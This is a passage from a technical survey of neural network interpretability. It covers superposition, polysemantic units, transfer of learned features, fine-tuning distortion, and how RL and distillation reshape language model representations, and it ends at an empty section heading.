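Clustering near an axis does not guarantee that each unit will carry exactly one feature. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that each unit will do so under certain conditions. A few hidden variables generate the data, and a network learns to classify the data through a layer with as many units as variables. Neither the variables nor the units' activations can be negative. Among networks that classify as well as possible and have the same total variance within classes, the one with the smallest average squared activation devotes one unit to each variable.

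A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Let two independent variables each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If each unit copies one variable, the average squared activation is 2 per unit, or 4 in total. Now let the first unit compute 0.8 times the first variable plus 0.6 times the second, and let the second unit do the reverse. The total variance is still 2, but the total average squared activation rises to 5.92, because each unit adds two positive quantities. A rotation would avoid this increase by making one of the weights negative, but that unit's activation would then sometimes have to be negative, which is not allowed. Requiring nonnegative activations therefore rules out rotations, and keeping activations small rules out the remaining mixtures.

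Zhou and Klindt tested the result with five hidden variables, which a fixed nonlinear network scrambled into observations. The variables followed an exponential distribution, so most values were small and a few were large. A second network, with a layer of five ReLU units before its readout, learned to sort the observations into 100 classes. To measure alignment, they paired each unit with one variable and averaged the correlations, so that a score of 1 means perfect one-to-one alignment. Each run lasted up to a million updates:

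| Weight decay | Runs reaching a score of 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90, among successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

Even without weight decay, a linear map could recover all five variables almost perfectly from the layer. Weight decay mainly affected how they were arranged. It penalises large weights rather than large activations, but smaller weights usually produce smaller activations, so it can substitute for the energy condition in the theorem.

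The role of sparsity is less clear. ReLU units stayed mixed when the variables lay on the surface of a sphere, but those variables were neither sparse nor restricted to positive values, so the result can't separate the two effects. In another test, Zhou and Klindt randomly flipped the signs of the exponential variables, which left their sizes, and therefore their sparsity, unchanged. Flipping 10% of the signs lowered the alignment score from 0.994 to 0.770, and flipping half lowered it to 0.049. Sparsity alone is therefore not enough to align the units, at least in this task. Moderate correlation between the variables reduced alignment only slightly.

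Removing the ReLU from the layer gave a more surprising result. With weight decay of 0.03, a linear layer reached a score of 0.968, although linear layers had stayed mixed without weight decay. By the rotation argument, neither a linear layer nor a penalty on squared weights can favour the units' axes. The most likely explanation is the optimiser, Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately and therefore treats the axes differently from other directions. Training with plain gradient descent could test this explanation. If it is correct, the nonlinearity is only one of several things that can align features with units.

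### Superposition

Zhou and Klindt's theorem assumes one unit for each variable. Elhage and colleagues instead assumed that the world contains far more useful features than a layer has units, and that each feature is absent from most inputs. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The hidden layer stores a single number, h = first feature − second feature. The output for the first feature is max(0, h), and the output for the second is max(0, −h).

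| Features present | Stored number | Output | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | yes |
| First only | 1 | (1, 0) | yes |
| Second only | −1 | (0, 1) | yes |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0) | no, misses both |

The network makes an error only when both features are on, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so the average squared error is 2p². The alternative is to store the first feature alone and always output 0 for the second, which gives an error of p. If each feature is on in 10% of inputs, sharing has an error of 0.02 and the dedicated arrangement has an error of 0.10. At 1%, the errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half. (If the dedicated network outputs the average value p for the missing feature instead of 0, its error is p(1 − p), and this shared code wins only below one third.)

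The nonlinearity at the output is essential because a linear readout cannot turn the unwanted −1 into 0. Even the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network recovers well.

Importance also affects the outcome. Suppose errors on the second feature count a tenth as much as errors on the first. Dropping the second feature then gives a loss of 0.1p, while sharing gives a loss of 1.1p², so sharing is better only if p is below about 0.09. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size on features with varying importance and sparsity, the second feature was either ignored, stored in superposition or given the dimension to itself, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. In their larger models, the less important features entered superposition first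 as sparsity increased.

The general trade-off is between the benefit of representing another feature and the interference it causes. For a linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss approximately as

sum over features of I(1 − ‖w‖²)² + sum over pairs of I(w·w′)²,

where w is a feature's direction, w′ is the direction of another feature and I is the importance of the feature that suffers the error. The first term falls as the network represents a feature more fully. The second grows as directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. A ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is on, which tips the balance towards sharing when features are sparse.

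A network trained to represent five features in two dimensions stored only the two most important when all five were always on. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon overlap by about 0.31, so each feature weakly activates its neighbours' outputs. A negative bias can remove this interference, but it also reduces the output for the feature that is present.

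High-dimensional layers have room for many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Some overlap is still unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps summed over all ordered pairs are at least d(d − m)/m. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the typical overlap is at least 0.095. At that level, one active feature adds little noise to the reading of another. If the overlaps have random signs, ten active features add noise of about 0.3, and 100 add about 0.95, which is almost as large as the signal of the feature being read.

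The number of features a layer can usefully hold also depends on how they are read. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear map must work for every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number active at once. If the features are read by searching for the sparsest explanation of the activations, the width only needs to grow in proportion to that number, apart from logarithmic factors.

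Sparsity can also be defined more precisely than "usually absent", using kurtosis, which measures how extreme a feature's rare large values are. In a related model with a simpler loss, reviewed in the same survey, features of intermediate importance share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. An on-or-off feature meets this condition if it is on in fewer than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%. This threshold and the cut-off of one half in the smallest example come from different models, so neither number applies directly to a language model.

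These experiments show that training can produce superposition. In most of them, though, the hidden layer is linear and only the output has a ReLU, so the hidden layer has no privileged basis and the meaningful objects in it are directions. When a layer with a privileged basis uses superposition, giving every feature a direction but having fewer units than features, the features cannot each have their own unit.

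### Incidental polysemanticity

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a research report by Victor Lecomte and colleagues, describes how units can also become polysemantic in a layer that has enough units for each feature to have its own. Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may by chance start out strongest on the same unit. If training then strengthens each feature where it started out strongest, that unit ends up representing both.

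The model has n features and m hidden units, where m is at least n. Each input contains exactly one feature, which the network has to reproduce. The m weights in Wᵢ set feature i's effect on each hidden unit, and the network uses the same weights, followed by a ReLU, to read the feature back out. The loss also includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values. Unlike a penalty on squares, this one is smaller when a feature is on a single unit than when it is spread over several. A feature on one unit with activation 1 adds λ to the loss, while the same feature spread evenly over 100 units, with activation 0.1 on each, adds 10λ.

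Three forces act on the weights. The first lengthens each feature's weight vector towards 1, so that the network can reproduce the feature. The second pushes apart the vectors of features that interfere, and the third is the penalty, which shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate. Leaving out interference and constant factors, the size of one weight w in feature i's list changes at the rate

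(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) × w − λ.

A weight's growth is proportional to its size, but its shrinkage is constant. If 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, the two balance at w = 0.2, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.1 shrinks. As small weights disappear, this threshold rises, until a single unit represents the whole feature, usually the one where the feature started out strongest.

For any two features, the chance that they start out strongest on the same unit is 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature triggers the other's output, and the resulting error drives at least one of them off the unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature gives the unit a positive activation and the other a negative one, and the output ReLUs separate them, as in the smallest example of superposition. The shared unit then causes no error, so nothing separates the features.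 Half of the collisions are of this kind. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about

n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m).

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic units at the narrowest width and 4 at the widest, and the observed numbers matched it well. Even with 16 units per feature, a few units remained mixed. Collisions become unlikely only when the number of units is comparable to the square of the number of features, about 65,000 here. A later workshop paper by the same group, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds that noise in the hidden units can have the same effect as the penalty.

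Readers of the original report objected that the features never occur together, so sharing a unit causes no error. This matters because if each feature were on independently with probability p, a shared pair would cause an average error of 2p², and giving each feature its own unit would remove it. But the pressure to separate them would be weak for rare features. At p = 0.01, the two occur together in one input in 10,000, and Lecomte and colleagues reply that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They did not vary the rate, so how quickly the effect disappears as it rises is unknown.

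Two other choices limit how far the model applies. It is trained with a penalty on the absolute sizes of activations, which few large networks use, as the original report acknowledges. Its shared units also depend on negative activations, which ReLU hidden units cannot have. A ReLU unit that carried two features would need another way to keep them apart, such as other units that indicate the context.

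### Why mixed units do not prove superposition

Both accounts predict units that respond to unrelated things, and so does a simple rotation. Researchers who look only at single units cannot distinguish the three. They would need to know the directions of the features and how many features the layer represents:

| Cause of mixing | Directions of the features | Number of features | Expected effect of a wider layer |
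|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation away from the units' axes | at right angles | no more than the units | none in particular |
| Incidental sharing | opposite for features that share a unit, otherwise at right angles | no more than the units | mixing declines slowly, until units number about the square of the features |
| Superposition | overlapping | more than the units | mixing can end once every feature has its own dimension |

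When two features share a unit incidentally, they point in opposite directions, just like an antipodal pair in superposition, so the directions alone may not distinguish the two cases. Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover the features, and they note that a set of features can meet this definition without outnumbering the dimensions. The decisive evidence for superposition in the sense used here would be finding more recoverable features than units.

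Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network. Researchers have to estimate their directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and the count is only as reliable as the estimates. Widening the layer is a direct experiment, but it changes what the network learns as well as how much room it has. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network represented. A wider language model might therefore stay just as crowded.

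Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a single mixed unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training briefly. If the features shared the unit by accident, each copy might come to track one of them. But duplication also adds a unit to the layer, so it could separate features in a crowded layer too. Success would show that separate units can track the two features, but not why the features originally shared one. Their report leaves open whether the final weights contain enough information to distinguish the causes, or whether one has to observe the unit during training.

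Other kinds of mixing fit neither account. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. One way to do so uses the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4.

ReLU units can approximate the squares of x + y and x − y, so some units respond when the sum is large and others when the difference is large. Someone who varied x and y separately would call every unit mixed, but x + y and x − y are the more natural features for this computation. The problem has only two dimensions, and a four-unit network learned this kind of solution in practice.

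The same essay mentions two possible reasons for mixing. A network may represent correlated features with a single unit because they usually appear together, and training may stay at a solution that is good enough but slightly worse than the best possible. Shi and colleagues report another possibility from an exact calculation for two features in one dimension. When both features are important and often present, the best arrangement can give them the same direction and output their average. That unit is mixed because the layer is too small, but the network has not stored both features, since it has lost the difference between them.

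In language models, some apparent mixing comes from words with more than one meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a unit may fire for both river banks and financial banks because it responds to the word "bank". Such a unit tracks one feature, the form of the word, so its response to two unrelated meanings is not evidence of superposition.

Superposition is still a plausible explanation for mixed units in large networks. The essay cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 units in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, or 1.7%, accounted for more than half of the variance in the unit's activity. A poor description doesn't show that a unit is mixed, but language surely has far more useful properties than such a model has units. The essay's author acknowledges having no demonstration of mixing without superposition in a real network,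 and expects superposition to cause a substantial share of the mixing researchers see, though no one has measured how large that share is.

### Training networks to keep features apart

If some mixing is avoidable, then a change in training should reduce it without making the network worse. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, achieved this in a network whose features they knew. They generated 512 features, each active in one input out of 64, and used a fixed random projection to compress them into 64 input dimensions. They then trained a network with a hidden layer of ReLU units to recover all 512. The features were in superposition in the input, but in the main experiments the hidden layer had 1,024 units, twice as many as it needed to give each feature its own unit.

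They presented each feature alone and called a unit monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its summed response came from a single feature. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but at low learning rates many units responded to a large fraction of all the features. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic unit each, five had two, and the remaining four had nearly monosemantic units. Every hidden layer had ample room, so a shortage of units cannot explain the mixing at low learning rates. The mixing also doesn't look like Lecomte's accidental pairs, because most of the mixed units responded to most of the features.

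The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, while the mixed ones had slightly positive biases. A negative bias stops a unit from firing unless its input is strong, which filters out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with the biases at about −1. No unit fires at that value, so training would never begin, and they solved this by applying a little weight decay to the biases alone. The decay slowly raised the biases until units began to fire, and they switched it off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was slightly lower than before.

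Some of the remaining departures from one unit per feature were useful. A small group of mixed units, about as many as the 64 input dimensions, together computed a linear correction that adjusted the network's confidence in its outputs. Where a feature had two units, the second helped the network distinguish the feature from interference that resembled it.

When the network had to compute the absolute value of each feature instead of just recovering it, negative starting biases worked only with a high learning rate or less bias decay. This is probably because the harder task needs more time in the range where units separate. More monosemantic networks also had lower losses on this task, so the solutions were no longer equally good.

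The main obstacle to using the method in large models is the width it requires. The networks needed somewhat more hidden units than features to give every feature its own unit, and simple attempts to reduce computation by making the layer sparse raised the loss substantially. Mixing also became unavoidable once features were so common that a typical input contained more than 64 of them, the number of input dimensions. In a language model with many more useful features than units, better starting biases could remove only the mixing not caused by the shortage of units.

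## Whether learned features help on new tasks

A unit that cleanly tracks one feature may be useful only for the task the network learned. Researchers test this by transfer, which means reusing part of a network trained on one task (the source task) for another (the target task). Transfer is also common in practice because many target tasks have too few examples to train a good network from random weights.

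### Three tests of transfer

In the strictest test, researchers freeze all the hidden units and fit only a new readout. If accuracy is high, a weighted sum of the existing activations is enough for the target task. The new readout is a linear probe, so it measures what information the last hidden layer contains but does not show which units or directions the information comes from.

Another test is to freeze only the lower layers and retrain the upper ones on the new task, starting from random weights. If the network then performs well, the frozen units are useful to the new layers. They may not represent the feature the task requires, however, because the new layers may compute it from their outputs.

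Full fine-tuning starts from the trained weights and updates all of them by gradient descent on the target task. It often gives the highest accuracy, but that accuracy is the weakest evidence about the original features because the units can change what they respond to during this training.

Each test needs a comparison with a network of the same shape whose hidden weights are still random. Random units preserve much of the information in the input, and a readout can use it well, as in lazy training. If a readout does as well on random units as on trained ones, training on the source task has contributed nothing useful. For full fine-tuning, the equivalent comparison is with a network trained on the new task from random weights.

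### General lower layers and specific upper layers

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured transfer layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer image classifier on each. They then copied the lower layers of one classifier, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half of the classes.

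The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. The first-layer units responded to edges and blobs of colour, which are useful for recognising almost anything. Copying the third layer as well reduced accuracy slightly, and copying the fourth to seventh reduced it more.

Specificity to the source classes explains only part of the loss in accuracy when layers are transferred to new classes. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze the copied layers and retrained the rest on the original classes. Accuracy still fell, mainly for cuts in the middle of the network, because units on either side of the cut had adjusted to each other during the original training and retraining the upper layers did not restore that arrangement. This effect caused most of the loss when the cut came after layer three, four or five, while specificity caused most of it after layer six or seven. Poor transfer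 from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that its features are specific to the source classes.

Transfer also worked less well when the tasks were less similar. With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by about 8% when the classes were split at random, but by 25% when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones. Even features learned on the dissimilar half did better than random weights, which gave near-chance accuracy once three or more layers were random. Training failed to converge with three random layers, however, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. Copying layers and then fine-tuning the whole network beat training on the target classes alone by 1.6% on average. Training for equally long without the other classes did not produce this gain, so some benefit of the source task survived fine-tuning.

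### Two digits in one image

Nobody knows exactly how much two tasks on ordinary photographs have in common, so in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) built tasks whose correlation they could control.

Mohamud and Brink's simplest model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with correlation α. The source label depends only on x₁ and the target label only on x₂. The network has a single linear hidden unit with weights w₁ and w₂. They trained this unit on the source task with a penalty on large weights, froze it, and refitted only the readout weight for the target task. When α is zero, w₂ is zero, so the unit carries no information about the target label and transfer fails. As α approaches 1, w₂ grows until it equals w₁.

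The penalty is essential to this result. A version with squared error, in which the desired output is x₁ itself, has a simple solution. If both inputs have variance 1 and λ is the strength of the penalty, then

w₂ = αλ / [(1 + λ)² − α²].

With λ = 0.1, w₂ is 0 at α = 0, about 0.05 at α = 0.5, and 0.225 at α = 0.9, where w₁ is 0.725. With no penalty, w₂ is 0 for any correlation below 1, because x₁ alone gives the right answer. Spreading the weight over two inputs that carry nearly the same information lowers the penalty, so the unit learns to respond to x₂, even though x₂ adds no information about the source label beyond what x₁ provides.

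Weak correlations between inputs can be enough for a learned feature to help on a new task when each task depends on many inputs. Suppose the labels in two tasks depend on the sums of two different sets of 100 inputs. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.05, the two sums have a correlation of 0.84, so a unit that tracks one sum also tracks the other quite well.

The main experiments used images with one digit on the left and another on the right. Each digit was either handwritten or taken from a house number in a street photograph. The right digit matched the left one with probability β and was otherwise random, so the correlation between "the left digit is 3" and "the right digit is 3" is exactly β. Mohamud and Brink gave the network the whole image but trained it to classify only the left digit. They then froze its hidden layers and fitted a new readout to classify the right digit.

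Accuracy on the right digit rose with β, as expected. But even at β = 0, where the left label carried no information about the right one, accuracy was well above the 10% from guessing, whereas the toy model had predicted complete failure.

One possible source of this information is the random starting weights, which connect every first-layer unit to both halves of the image. To test this in a network without convolutions, Mohamud and Brink set all the weights from the right half to zero before training. At β = 0, this made the network slightly better at naming the left digit, but a new readout still recovered the right digit about as well as after an ordinary random start:

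| Left digit | Right digit | Left accuracy, random start | Left accuracy, zero start | Right accuracy, zero start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Handwritten | 97.76% | 98.13% | about 49% |
| Handwritten | House number | 97.85% | 97.99% | about 20% |
| House number | Handwritten | 77.74% | 79.43% | about 69% |
| House number | House number | 78.89% | 79.99% | about 19% |

Recovering the right digit therefore doesn't require leftover random weights. Mohamud and Brink explain that SGD slightly disturbs the zero weights. Each update adds multiples of the inputs to the weights, which suggests that the disturbances contain information about the right digits. If an update averaged over all possible images, the right digits would add only a multiple of their average. A batch of 256 images is too small for the differences between digits to cancel completely, so the weights pick up faint mixtures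 of right-hand digits, which a new readout can amplify. Larger errors on the left digit would cause larger disturbances. That may be why handwritten digits on the right were easier to recover next to house numbers than next to other handwritten digits, though house numbers on the right showed no such difference.

Convolutional networks did better at low correlations. They apply the same weights at every position in the image, so a unit that detects a stroke on the left has copies that detect strokes on the right. The two tasks can therefore share useful features even when their labels are completely uncorrelated.

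These experiments lack an important control, a new readout on an untrained network. A random hidden layer would also carry information about the right digit, perhaps more than the trained one. The results show that irrelevant information can survive training, but not whether training on the left digits helped with the right ones.

Mohamud and Brink also trained a network to distinguish dogs from cats and tested it on other pairs of photographs. Even without a new readout, it separated camels from beds and cattle from beds very well, but did slightly worse than chance on coffee versus coins and coffee versus bread. They suggest that the network used the setting, since dogs, camels and cattle tend to appear outdoors, and cats and beds indoors. But camels and cattle also look more like dogs than beds do, so it may have used the animal's shape instead.

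### Directions that match the training labels

The dissimilar halves of ImageNet suggested that training can make a layer less suitable for distant tasks. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, found a property of the whole layer that helps explain why. They listed a layer's activations on many examples and used the singular value decomposition to split the list into patterns. Each pattern uᵢ assigns a number to every example, and its singular value σᵢ measures how strongly it appears in the activations. If y is the list of labels, the alignment at a threshold τ is

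sum of (uᵢ·y)² over all patterns with σᵢ ≥ τ.

A new readout learns quickly when alignment is high, meaning that the labels mostly follow the layer's strongest patterns. If gradient descent starts the readout at zero, each step multiplies the error along pattern i by 1 − ησᵢ², where η is the learning rate and σᵢ is the pattern's singular value. For two patterns with singular values 6 and 1 and η = 0.02, after five steps almost none of the squared error remains along the strong pattern, but 82% remains along the weak one. The total squared error therefore falls to about 8% of its initial value if 90% of it started on the strong pattern, but only to about 74% if 10% started there.

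Training increased alignment with the source labels in networks of many depths and widths, with several nonlinearities and optimisers. Alignment increased even when Imani and colleagues shuffled the labels of handwritten digits, so that the networks could only memorise which label went with which image. High alignment with the training labels is therefore not evidence that a layer has learned meaningful features.

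Alignment with a different task is more informative. Imani and colleagues generated tasks of the form "if X is above 0.5, output Y, otherwise output Z", choosing X, Y and Z from six independent variables. They trained a network with 60 hidden units on one such task, then fitted new readouts for other tasks with 100 examples. The trained layer did better than both the untrained layer and the raw inputs when the new task used the same three variables in another order, but worse than both when it used the other three variables. Without the untrained layer for comparison, a researcher might have credited training for any above-chance success on the task with different variables, even though training had made performance worse.

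Features learned on one task can severely harm performance on another. Imani and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Amazon product photographs with random labels. They then fine-tuned it on correctly labelled photographs of the same 31 kinds of object, taken with another camera. It reached 4.7% accuracy, compared with 88.0% without the training on random labels.

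### What one run leaves out

A network can also fail to learn useful features while learning a sensible task. If a network is trained to tell bananas from red apples, colour perfectly predicts shape, so once the network has learned colour, it has no error left from which to learn shape. If the new task is to tell bananas from lemons, the network needs shape, because both are yellow.

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, define this idea precisely. One set of units contains information that a second set lacks if a linear readout can reach a lower loss using both sets than using the second alone. This depends on the data, so in the fruit example, shape adds nothing to colour on the source task but a great deal on the target task.

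Weight decay makes the loss of redundant features more likely. In experiments by Tian and by Zhou and Klindt, it helped units learn features and align with them, but it also shrinks any weights that the source task does not need. Zhang and Bottou trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then fitted a new readout for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. A little weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and transferred to CIFAR-10, weight decay cut target accuracy much less, from 78.9% to 75.9%. This makes sense if telling 100 classes apart requires most of the features needed for ten.

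They then trained several networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. They joined the last hidden layers side by side, froze them, and fitted one new readout on top. The target tasks included iNaturalist, which asks for the species of plants and animals. Accuracies are in percent:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet (source) | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
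| One ResNet50, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four ResNet50s trained together as one | 94 million | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 million | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 million | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

Joining ten networks raised accuracy by 2.8 points on the source task and 11.7 points on iNaturalist. Size alone does not explain the gain, because the much larger wide network barely improved on iNaturalist. The two sets of four networks give a more direct comparison because they have the same architecture. When the four were trained together, one accounted for most of the performance, and training put little pressure on the others to learn features of their own.

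Some of the gain could come from averaging out noise, because ten networks provide ten estimates of any feature they share. But another experiment supports the view that a single run leaves features out. Zhang and Bottou saved five copies of one network at intervals during training with a high learning rate, and joined them. On tasks with only one or five examples per class, the five copies did about as well as five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single copy. So a run can find useful features and later lose them. Accuracy on the source task is clearly a poor measure of how much the units of separate runs differ, so the units have to be compared directly.

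### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can also damage features that remain after training on the source task. Zhang and Bottou got poor results when they fine-tuned their joined networks as a single network, but very good results when they fine-tuned each network separately and then joined them.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains one way fine-tuning can damage pretrained features. If the target is the sum of two inputs, a linear unit with incoming weights (0.71, 0.71) already points in the right direction and needs only a readout weight of 1.41. But suppose every fine-tuning example has a second input of zero.

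Fitting the readout alone gives the right weight and the right answer for all inputs. Training both layers together, with the readout weight starting at zero, distorts the hidden unit even though it was perfect at the start. The update formula multiplies the error by the input, and the second input is zero in every fine-tuning example, so only the first incoming weight changes. With small steps, training stops when the incoming weights are (1.13, 0.71) and the readout weight is 0.88. The network is then correct on every fine-tuning example, but it multiplies the second input by 0.62 instead of 1.

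Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten pairs of image datasets. On images like those used in training, average accuracy was 85% with fine-tuning and 83% with frozen features. On images of a different kind, such as sketches, it was 59% with fine-tuning and 66% with frozen features. They propose fitting the readout first and then fine-tuning. In the example above, the fitted readout leaves no error, so fine-tuning doesn't change the incoming weights. In the experiments, this method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. When the original features were poorer, however, fine-tuning could do better than frozen features on unfamiliar images.

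Adapting a network to a new task sometimes barely changes its features. The method MAML trains a network so that a few more steps will adapt it to a new task. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019) reports that these steps changed the readout but hardly altered the hidden layers.

### New features or new uses in language models

The same question arises for language models, which usually go through several kinds of training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. This is called distillation when another model wrote the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Either stage could build new features or change when the model uses existing ones.

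Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) to the same base models with the same mathematics problems. They compared the results using a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions). A crosscoder learns one list of directions for two models and gives each direction a separate strength in each model. Most directions were about equally strong before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning added many directions that were nearly exclusive to the tuned model and lost others that the base model had, and RL did both much less. Performance on other subjects also changed more after supervised fine-tuning than after RL. On commonsense questions, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after supervised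 fine-tuning, but only to 76.1% after RL.

Shi and colleagues also corrected up to 56% of the answers on one test by amplifying a few directions in the base models. But they used only questions that the base model had got wrong and the RL model had got right, and random guessing would correct about 25% of four-option questions. The count of new directions may also be too low, because standard crosscoders can miss them. In ten models with known, narrow fine-tuning, *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found the relevant direction in all ten, while standard crosscoders found it in only four or five.

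Further training can give an existing direction in a model's activations a new effect. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model interrupts its reasoning with a word such as "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran a base model on reasoning texts and computed a direction by subtracting its overall average activation from its average activation shortly before backtracks. Adding this direction to the activations of a distilled version of the model made it backtrack more often, but adding it to the base model's activations did not make the base model backtrack. Distillation had therefore changed how later layers used the direction. The direction was also active in many places where no backtracking followed, so it is only part of the mechanism.

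Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage over a base model comes from when it uses each reasoning behaviour. They sorted the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained one vector per category to produce that behaviour in the base model. The base model then generated the answers, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

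This combination recovered about 76% of the gap in mathematics scores between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained by RL, but only 11% for four distilled models. Random vectors made the base model worse, so the content of the vectors mattered. The low figure for distilled models could mean that distillation builds new mechanisms, or that the search for vectors failed. Ward and colleagues used one of the same distilled models and could not make its base model backtrack, which favours the first explanation, at least for backtracking.

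A gain in test scores may also have little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a small model before, during and after RL. Most of the change was in about ten directions in a late layer, and the directions that RL strengthened mainly concerned formatting, such as the breaks between steps. Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. The share of answers that were correct regardless of format changed much less. Longer training raised that share from 30.0% to 40.8%, so RL did not affect only formatting.

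Du and colleagues also examined 29 problems that another base model got wrong with its most likely answer but solved after RL. The base model solved all of them at least once in 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts succeeded. The model could already solve these problems before RL, but RL made it more reliable.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL selected and refined reasoning patterns from earlier training, with no sign of new ones. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that, in small models that learned tic-tac-toe, RL changed which features dominated the middle layers without adding or removing information about the concepts tested. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reorganised how activations develop over a whole chain of reasoning, which is compatible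 with the other findings because a model can use the same directions in a different order.

The evidence suggests that RL mainly reuses what the model has already learned, while distillation involves more new learning. But this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, and longer RL on larger models could have different effects. It is also usually unclear whether an apparently new behaviour was absent from the base model or just rare, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out.

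### When transfer is evidence for a feature

Successful transfer is good evidence that the units track a particular feature if the experimenter names the feature in advance, freezes the units, uses target data in which the feature varies independently of the source labels, and gets a better result than with random weights.

High accuracy at telling camels from beds is poor evidence that a unit in the dog-and-cat network tracks outdoor scenes, because the object's shape also separates the two. A better test is to predict the setting in photographs of dogs, cats, camels and beds, with each shown equally often indoors and outdoors. If the frozen unit predicts the setting by itself, and the best unit from an untrained network does much worse on fresh photographs, training has produced a unit that tracks outdoor scenes across all these subjects. A readout on the whole layer could show only that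 the setting can be decoded from that layer. Neither result would show that the original network used the setting to tell dogs from cats. Showing that requires an intervention while the network performs that task.

Failed transfer is harder to interpret. A linear readout can miss a feature that another layer could extract, and retrained layers can fail to work with frozen ones for the reasons Yosinski and colleagues found. The network may also have learned the feature earlier in training, then lost it because it no longer helped on the source task.

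## Whether the same units appear in separate training runs

When Zhang and Bottou joined networks trained from different seeds, the combined network did much better on new tasks than any of the individual networks, so such networks probably learn partly different features. To find out how different the features are, researchers train the same architecture several times, run every network on the same inputs, and look for units in different networks that respond alike.

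### Matching units by behaviour

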